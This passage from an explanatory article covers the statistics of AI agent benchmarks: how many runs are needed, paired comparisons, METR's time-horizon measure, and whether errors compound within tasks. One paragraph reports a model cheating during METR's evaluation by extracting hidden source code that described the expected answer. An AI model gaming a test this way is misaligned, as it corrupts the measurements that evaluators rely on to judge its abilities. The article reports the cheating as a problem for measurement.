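The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the agents are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. They applied the formula to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiment.

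| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Nine runs of each of two agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified add up to 9,000 attempts. Since σ can't exceed 2.24 points on 500 independent tasks, detecting a 2-point difference never takes more than 20 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference never takes more than 79.

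Some benchmarks now run each task more than once. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, and DeepSWE uses four. With four attempts at each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, variation between attempts gives the pass@1 score a standard deviation of at most 2.4 points.

The table treats the tasks as fixed, so even 36 runs would only establish which agent is better on those 500 tasks. For a conclusion about similar tasks, testers should compare the two agents task by task. Suppose agents X and Y each attempt 500 tasks once:

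| | Y passes | Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| X passes | 270 | 30 |
| X fails | 45 | 155 |

Agent X scores 60% and agent Y scores 63% on the same tasks. If they had run separate sets of tasks, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 3.1 points. A paired comparison subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task. This lowers the standard error to 1.7 points because the difference is 0 on the 425 tasks where the agents agree.

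McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses only the 75 tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. The test statistic is (|45 − 30| − 1)²/75, or about 2.6. This is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so Y's lead could still be due to chance.

Pairing helps because agents tend to find the same tasks hard, and that shared difficulty drops out of the difference. The randomness of the attempts doesn't drop out, since each agent has its own. So pairing doesn't reduce the numbers of runs in the table above, but it combines well with averaging over repeated attempts. For two models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates the smallest significant difference as follows:

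| | One attempt per problem | Average of many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang also found that on many benchmarks, with one attempt per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. On SWE-bench Verified, two agents that solve around 60% of the tasks would therefore need to be about 4 points apart for single runs to distinguish them. The top thirty entries on its leaderboard span only 8.8 points, so single runs can't separate most of them from their neighbors.

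Miller gives a way to plan the size of a benchmark. If two models' chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 independent questions, even with no noise from the attempts. With 198 questions and one attempt at each, the smallest difference a test would reliably detect is 13.2 points. With ten attempts at each, it is 7.5 points.

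More runs don't remove errors that are the same in every run. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The 6-point gap between machine set-ups in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* also persists across runs if each laboratory always uses its own set-up.

A team that tests agents on a single task can't average out run-to-run variation across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the result by how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The standard deviation of scores within a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores.

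In one study's comparisons of two agents on the same model, the weaker agent had the higher three-run average 28% to 44% of the time. Distinguishing the agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The study used continuous scores rather than pass-or-fail results, so these numbers don't carry over directly to pass@1. For a single pass-or-fail task, the same sample-size formula gives about 98 attempts per agent to detect a difference of 20 percentage points when the pass rate p is near 0.5.

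## How does single-attempt success fall as tasks get longer?

An agent's pass@1 usually falls as its tasks get longer. The simplest explanation is that a longer task contains more steps, and any of them can go wrong.

### The compounding argument

Suppose a task takes T steps, the agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the probability of success is

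(1 − e)^T

With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the agent completes a 100-step task 36.6% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it succeeds 90.5% of the time.

| Steps | 1% chance of a mistake per step | 0.1% chance of a mistake per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. On a benchmark of 10-step tasks, this improvement would raise the success rate by less than 9 percentage points.

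The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, but coding agents often do. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − r). An agent that makes a mistake at 1% of steps and fixes 90% of them succeeds on 90.5% of 100-step tasks, compared with 36.6% if it fixed none.

Repairs of this kind only slow the decline, but a check at the end can also change its shape. Suppose the agent tests its finished work and has an 80% chance of fixing whatever is wrong. With a 1% chance of a mistake per step, it succeeds on 87.3% of 100-step tasks and 80% of 1,000-step tasks, even though nearly every attempt at the longer tasks contains a mistake. In practice, ten mistakes are harder to find and fix than one, so the 80% chance would probably also fall on longer tasks.

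How well an agent recovers from its mistakes depends on the task. An agent can notice a coding mistake when a test fails, but refunding the wrong customer may produce no error. Researchers therefore measure how success falls with length by running agents on whole tasks of different lengths.

### Measuring length in human time

Counting steps is an awkward way to compare agents on task length, since one agent may edit a file in a single step and another in five. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, instead measures each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR introduced this method in March 2025.

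METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For tasks where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" would take a new hire two hours, and someone familiar with the code might need less.

An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

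probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) cites METR's measurements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These horizons correspond to a β of about 1.

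The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The curve shows pass@1 as a function of task length. Like any pass@1 score, each point is an average over tasks that may differ greatly. For example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

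METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

A long task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR regards 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

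### Time horizons in November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report that the best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the 2025 estimate of 7 months.

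Individual horizons this long are uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set of tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The older set contained few very long tasks, and their human completion times were more often guesses than those for shorter tasks.

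The horizons also depend on the human times. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about those times. An error in the times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is much better established than any one model's horizon.

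Cheating can also affect the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating attempts.

Success also doesn't fall evenly as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. An agent therefore needs to improve much less to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30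 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord suggested a simpler curve for METR's data. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an attempt that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human task time. Success then halves with each additional h of task length, much as a radioactive substance decays:

probability of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

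This is the compounding formula with task length measured in minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The horizon for a success rate q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes.

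Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, assuming that horizons doubled every 7 months. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap would be about 22 months.

The constant-hazard curve is close to METR's logistic curve on the tasks that matter most for these comparisons. The table uses β = 1 for the logistic curve.

| Task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
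|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| 1/4 | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| 1/2 | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 11.1% |

The two curves differ by less than 5 percentage points up to the 50% horizon and separate only on much longer tasks. Ord judged that they fit METR's data about equally well and preferred the constant-hazard curve because it has one parameter instead of two. But he compared them by eye on charts of six agents and called for a formal statistical test.

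People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction at 12 hours as 6.25%, but success that halves every 1.5 hours would fall to 0.4% by then, so the gap is larger than he suggests. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the average combines experts who rarely fail with others who often do.

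Ord suggested, based on the constant hazard, that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. He has since concluded that their hazard probably declines during a task, but Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this kind can't establish that.

### Ten models at four task lengths

Khanal and colleagues designed a benchmark to study task length directly. Its 396 tasks are divided equally among software engineering, web research and document processing. Each domain has 33 short tasks, which take a person up to 5 minutes, 33 medium ones (5 to 30 minutes), 33 long ones (30 minutes to 2 hours) and 33 very long ones (2 hours or more).

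Ten open models made three attempts at each task in each of two scaffolds. Some attempts were lost, leaving 23,392. In the basic scaffold, mean pass@1 fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium tasks and 50.5% on long ones, and was 52.1% on very long ones.

Most of the decline came between short and medium tasks, roughly the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely got harder. The very long tasks were slightly easier than the long ones. The time a task takes a human is evidently only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent, and the relationship between the two may differ from one set of tasks to another.

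Khanal and colleagues also found differences among the three domains using a partial-credit measure they call the Graceful Degradation Score. They split each task into three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and an attempt's score is the total weight of the subtasks it completes.

| Domain | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
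| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The score halved in software engineering but hardly changed in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long. If mistakes compound over an agent's actions, the document tasks are effectively much shorter.

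Averaged over all domains, partial credit fell from 0.81 on short tasks to 0.59 on very long ones, a decline similar to that of pass@1. Partial credit exceeded pass@1 by 5 points on short tasks, 6 on medium, 10 on long and 6 on very long. Since successful attempts score 1, these figures imply that failed attempts earned only about 13 to 21% of the credit on average, so most failures on this benchmark were not near misses.

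Some of the decline may also come from the test's limits. The scaffold stopped an attempt after 120,000 input tokens, or when the agent repeated the same call three times within six steps. A long task is more likely to reach the token limit, and an agent with a larger budget might have finished it.

### Does success fall faster than compounding predicts?

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success declines faster than it would if mistakes were independent, which they call "super-linear" decay. Their baseline treats a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. If a model's pass@1 on short tasks is p, its predicted pass@1 is p² on medium tasks and p⁴ on long ones.

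They support the claim with two examples, Mistral Nemo on medium tasks and Qwen3 30B on long ones. The table below applies the same baseline to all ten models, with the predictions in parentheses.

| Model | Short | Medium (p²) | Long (p⁴) | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% (86.3%) | 84.8% (74.5%) | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% (88.2%) | 78.8% (77.7%) | 79.8% |
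| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% (88.2%) | 81.8% (77.7%) | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% (90.1%) | 78.8% (81.1%) | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% (65.3%) | 44.4% (42.6%) | 51.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 52.5% (54.3%) | 62.6% (29.5%) | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% (55.8%) | 37.4% (31.1%) | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% (57.5%) | 22.2% (33.0%) | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% (28.6%) | 12.1% (8.2%) | 8.1% |
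| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% (6.4%) | 2.0% (0.4%) | 8.1% |

On medium tasks, six of the ten models scored below their baselines, GLM-4.5 Air by only 0.2 points. On long tasks, only two did. One was GLM-4.5 Air, which fell short by about 2 points, well within its margin of error of 8.6. Mistral 24B scored more than twice its baseline. The claim therefore holds for some models between short and medium tasks, but not in general.

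The result also depends on the exponents. Two and four roughly match how the number of steps grows in the study's software examples, where a successful attempt takes 4 to 6 steps on a short task, 8 to 15 on a medium one and 15 to 25 on a long one. But a long task takes a human at least six times as long as any short one. With p⁶ as the baseline, all ten models do better on long tasks than compounding predicts.

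Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to positively correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to make more mistakes. But at a given error rate per step, positive correlation makes a flawless attempt more likely. If each of two steps fails with probability e, both succeed with probability (1 − e)² + c, where c is the covariance between the two failures. A positive c makes success more likely than it would be with independent failures, because the same number of mistakes spoils fewer attempts when they occur together.

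If success falls faster than compounding alone would predict, there must be another cause, such as harder steps in longer tasks. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its attempts at short tasks and 25% of its attempts at very long ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the first subtask of a very long task is larger or harder.

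Their advice to split long tasks into short ones has a related problem. They estimate that splitting could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its pass@1 on very long tasks, to 92.9%, its pass@1 on short ones. But every piece has to succeed, and four independent pieces at 92.9% each would all succeed only 74.5% of the time, which is worse than attempting the whole task at once. Splitting helps if someone can check each piece and redo the failures, as with the repairs described earlier.

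### Changes of rank and of variance

Models' ranking on short tasks may not hold on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were nearly tied on short tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but on very long tasks Llama succeeded in 54.5% of attempts and Qwen3 in 34.3%. Success also varied with the type of work. On the two longer groups of tasks combined, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 68.2% of attempts at web research but only 12.1% at software engineering, while GLM-4.5 Air did better at software engineering (77.3%) than at web research (50.0%).

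Some of the reported changes of rank are less convincing. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on short tasks to fourth on very long ones, but the top four were within 2 points of each other on short tasks, so its first place meant little. Its 28-point fall in pass@1 is more informative, since the other three lost only 11 to 14 points. Khanal and colleagues also say Llama 3.3 70B rose from fifth or sixth place to third or fourth, but by the scores above it was seventh and then sixth.

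To measure whether longer tasks make results less predictable, the researchers use the Variance Amplification Factor, which is the variance of results on long and very long tasks divided by the variance on short and medium ones. The four strongest models had factors of 2.37 to 2.60, and the other six had factors of 0.26 to 1.26. The researchers call a high factor a "capability signature" and recommend choosing models that have both a high factor and a high pass@1 on long tasks.

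Yet the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), as in the previous section, so it changes with the pass rate. The last column below shows the ratio of p(1 − p), calculated from the published pass rates alone.

| Model | Pass rate, short and medium | Pass rate, long and very long | Published factor | Ratio of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
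| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The factor adds little information beyond the two pass rates. The strongest models have high factors because they almost always pass the shorter tasks, so their variance on those tasks is small. The factor is a poor criterion for choosing a model, since a model that passed 95% of attempts at every length would be better than all ten models but have a factor of only 1.

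### Meltdowns and notes

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to loop or contradict itself. They computed the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, a measure of variety that is 0 if all the calls use the same tool. They counted a meltdown as beginning when the entropy exceeded 1.711 bits and was higher than it had been five calls earlier. By this test, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its attempts at very long tasks, MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, Kimi K2.5 in 4%, and the other seven models in 0%. The researchers suggest that the strongest models melt down more because they try more ambitious strategies.

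The measure probably doesn't detect meltdowns, though. The entropy of five calls exceeds 1.711 bits only if they include at least four different tools. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, changes it and runs the tests would meet that condition during normal work. An agent stuck repeating one call would have an entropy of 0. The researchers haven't yet compared the measure with meltdowns identified by hand.

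The second scaffold let agents write notes and showed them those notes at every turn. With these notes, average partial credit on the two longer task groups didn't rise for any model, and it fell by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral 24B. The researchers think that writing and rereading notes used up steps and context that the agents needed for the task. The scaffold was one simple form of memory, tested under a tight token limit, so other designs may do better.

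### Varying only the number of steps

Long and short tasks in these benchmarks differ in more than length. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) used four generated tasks in which the number of steps could change while the type of work stayed the same. In three of them, the model tracked account balances through a series of transactions, followed a variable through a series of assignments, or applied a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, an agentic task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool to find each next link.

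Nine models produced 10,664 trajectories on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task type, Mittal compared three shapes of decline: a geometric curve (as in the compounding formula), a straight line, and a sudden drop at some threshold. Mittal scored them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The geometric curve scored best in 28 cases and the threshold in the other eight.

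This supports compounding as a first approximation, but winning against two alternatives doesn't make a curve accurate. The agentic task shows some large departures from it:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

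Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% at 8 steps and 13% at 16. If its chance of a mistake were constant at each step, it would have scored about 76% at 16. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts per figure, but the gap between 76% and 13% is too large to be noise. Three of the nine models would have had perfect scores on a test that stopped at 4 steps. All nine are old by current standards, so the steepness of their decline is weak evidence about today's agents.

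Mittal also tested whether the cause was the number of steps or the growing amount of text the model had to read. Shortening the history the model could see made success fall faster as steps increased. Giving all the instructions in a single turn lowered success but left the rate of decline about the same. The growing text therefore doesn't seem to explain the decline on these tasks, although shortening the history may have removed information the model needed.

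The study's projections for real benchmarks are unreliable. From an average per-step reliability of 0.61, the study projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. The compounding formula, however, gives about 2% (0.61⁸) for 8 steps and practically zero for 100.

On long trajectories, the models got an average of 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, meaning that an attempt that hasn't yet failed becomes more likely to fail as the task goes on. But the averages include steps after the first mistake, and one wrong account balance can make later balances wrong too. Accuracy could therefore fall in this way even if the hazard stayed constant.

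## Does the falling curve show that errors build up within a task?

A falling curve of pass@1 against task length doesn't show whether errors build up within a task. Each length on the curve has its own set of tasks, and each attempt contributes only a pass or a failure at the end. An agent that becomes more error-prone as it works can have the same curve as one whose chance of a mistake stays the same. Telling them apart takes repeated attempts at the same task, or a record of what happened during each attempt.

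### From a constant hazard to a declining one

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard he had proposed the year before. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, the shape κ, to the constant-hazard formula:

probability of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^κ)

As before, t is the time a task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon. The hazard is constant if the shape is 1, falls as the task goes on if the shape is below 1, and rises if it is above 1.

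Hamilton's estimates of the shape were below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Ord was convinced because every model's shape was significantly below 1. He didn't count the better fit as decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The shape had also barely changed over the years. Newer models did better because their hazard was lower throughout the task.

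The shape makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon:

| Task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 (most agents) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 22.4% |

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower shape succeeds more often on tasks longer than that horizon and less often on shorter ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, lowering the shape from 1 to 0.6 cuts the 99% horizon from 23 minutes to about 84 seconds.

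METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord therefore regards 99% horizons as very uncertain. He is more confident that agents' hazards decline during a task, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the fits.

### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy. The agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on hard tasks and 1,000 minutes on easy ones. Its hazard is constant within each task.

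| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99.3% | 75% |
| 100 minutes | 0.1% | 93.3% | 47% |
| 200 minutes | 0.0001% | 87.1% | 44% |

If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a 75% success rate at 10 minutes would mean about 5% at 100 minutes. The average is 47% instead, and it falls only 3 more points by 200 minutes. The decline slows because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at 100 minutes, so making tasks longer can lower its success only on the easy ones. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable after the early part of a task.

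Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. He noted that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, and that averaging them would make the hazard appear to decline even if it was constant within each task. He didn't return to the point when he revised his view.

METR's data contain strong signs of such differences. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the repeated attempts by agent and task, and found that 83% of the groups were all passes or all failures. If an agent's chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% would have been. So either tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a given agent, or attempts at the same task tend to share faults. Task differences probably explain more of the gap, since a 30-minute task may need knowledge that one agent has and another lacks.

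### Which hazards fit a given curve

Zhao worked out how much a curve can reveal when tasks differ in this way. In this model, each task has a difficulty Z, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and the agent passes a task of length t with probability

e^(−Z · t^κ)

The shape κ now describes the hazard within each task, and Z can vary between tasks in any way, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. METR's logistic curve, which has slope β, averages over these tasks. Zhao proves that such a curve is compatible with a within-task shape κ if and only if κ is at least β.

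The limit runs in one direction because mixing easy and hard tasks can flatten the average curve but can't steepen it. If β for the average curve is 0.8, the hazard within tasks may be declining, constant or rising. If β is 1, the hazard may be constant or rising, and if β is above 1, it must be rising.

Readers can quickly check a published result, because the slope is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In this model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope of about 1 leaves little room for a declining hazard.

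The same limit applies to Hamilton's fits. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is 0.6 or more. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and widely varying difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than for most agents.

### What a second attempt adds

The agent described earlier passes 47% of 100-minute tasks. If all those tasks were equally hard for it, two independent attempts at the same task would both pass 0.47², or 22%, of the time. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, both attempts pass 44% of the time, because the agent passes nearly all the easy tasks twice. The pass@1 curve is the same in both cases, but running each task twice distinguishes them.

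That 44% is also the agent's pass@1 at 200 minutes, and the match is no coincidence. Two independent attempts at a task both pass with probability

(e^(−Z · t^κ))² = e^(−2Z · t^κ) = e^(−Z · (2^(1/κ) · t)^κ)

The last expression is the chance of passing a single attempt at a task 2^(1/κ) times as long. Averaged over tasks, pass^2 (the chance that both attempts pass) therefore equals pass@1 at 2^(1/κ) times the length. This factor is 2 if the hazard is constant (κ = 1), 4 if κ is 0.5, and about 1.4 if κ is 2.

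The table shows three hazards that all give the same pass@1 curve, with β = 0.8, and their results at the 50% horizon.

| Hazard within each task | pass@1 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining (κ = 0.8) | 50% | 33.3% |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 50% | 36.5% |
| Rising (κ = 2) | 50% | 43.1% |

A rising hazard goes with more agreement between attempts at the same task. It makes success on each task fall steeply with length, so the average can stay flat only if tasks differ more from one another. More tasks then pass on almost every attempt or almost none.

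The comparison also works without the Weibull formula. If the average hazard since the start of a task never increases, pass^2 at any length can't be higher than pass@1 at twice that length. A higher pass^2 would show that the hazard rises at some point, provided the attempts are independent and the mix of difficulties doesn't change with length.

### Repeated attempts in METR's data

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's results, with 170 and 228 tasks, using tasks that a model had attempted at least twice. Zhao estimated 1/κ, so values above 1 mean the hazard declines and values below 1 mean it rises.

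In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval entirely above 1. The analyses therefore did not find a declining hazard, which is weaker than evidence that there isn't one. But many of the strongest models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, had intervals entirely below 1, and the table gives the number of such models. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the estimate was 0.53, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.93.

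| Attempts or tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of attempts | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row guards against faults shared by attempts launched together, such as a server problem. Shared faults can make these attempts agree more often for reasons unrelated to the task, which makes the hazard seem to rise. Zhao found no clear sign that attempts launched together were correlated, but the test was weak. In simulations, it detected a correlation of 0.1 only 5 to 13% of the time.

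The last row is a more serious problem for the result. It excludes tasks whose human times METR had to estimate, and without them, none of the ten strongest models in the newer release had an interval entirely below 1. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the median estimate across all eligible models in that release also rose from 0.66 to 0.78, closer to a constant hazard.

Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's separate analysis of the same data, which Zhao cites, suggests that the hazard rises during a task. The task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

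So the repeated attempts don't support Ord's revision, and for the strongest models they suggest the opposite. But they show how errors develop within a task only if one further assumption holds.

### The prefix assumption

METR's four-hour tasks are different tasks from its two-hour ones, not longer versions of them, and nobody observes the first two hours of a four-hour task as a separate task. Reading the results as a hazard within tasks requires assuming that a long task's first steps are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

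Suppose an agent passes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | First 24 steps of the long task | Last 24 steps | Whole long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later steps are harder | 90% | 66.7% | 60% |
| The long task is harder throughout | 77.5% | 77.5% | 60% |

In the first case, the agent's failure rate rises as it works. In the second, the rate is the same in both halves of the long task, but higher than in the short one. Final results can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Zhao proves that if lengthening a task never raises an agent's chance of passing it, some model that satisfies the prefix assumption will reproduce the final results exactly, even if the assumption is false. More attempts or a better statistical method can't remove this limitation.

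Final results can sometimes rule out the assumption. The simplest case is when an agent does better on longer tasks, as Llama 3.3 70B did on the very long tasks in the study by Khanal and colleagues. Apart from noise, this couldn't happen if the very long tasks were just long tasks with more steps added.

### The same steps in a short task and a long one

Zhao tested the assumption with arithmetic tasks in which every step has a known answer. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, a and b. At each step it multiplies the previous result by the next number in list a and adds the next number in list b. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, so the first 24 answers should be equally easy to find in both.

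In a pilot, the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted the short and long versions of 100 tasks eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts (87.1%) at the short version and 573 of 800 (71.6%) at the long one. It did worse on the long version for 65 tasks, better for 17 and equally well for 18.

The effect recurred with new tasks and different sampling settings, ranging from 9.5 to 14.0 percentage points. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, on tasks of 48 and 96 steps, it was 31.5 points. The prefix assumption therefore failed every time, even though the experiment was designed to make it plausible.

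A long task has longer lists in the prompt than a short one and asks for more answers. To separate these two effects, Zhao used prompts that contained the long lists but asked for only the first half of the answers. Those prompts needed an extra sentence of instruction, so Zhao measured the effect of that sentence too. The table shows how many percentage points each change contributed to the drop in accuracy.

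| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More answers requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Extra sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total (rounded) | 9.5 | 31.5 |

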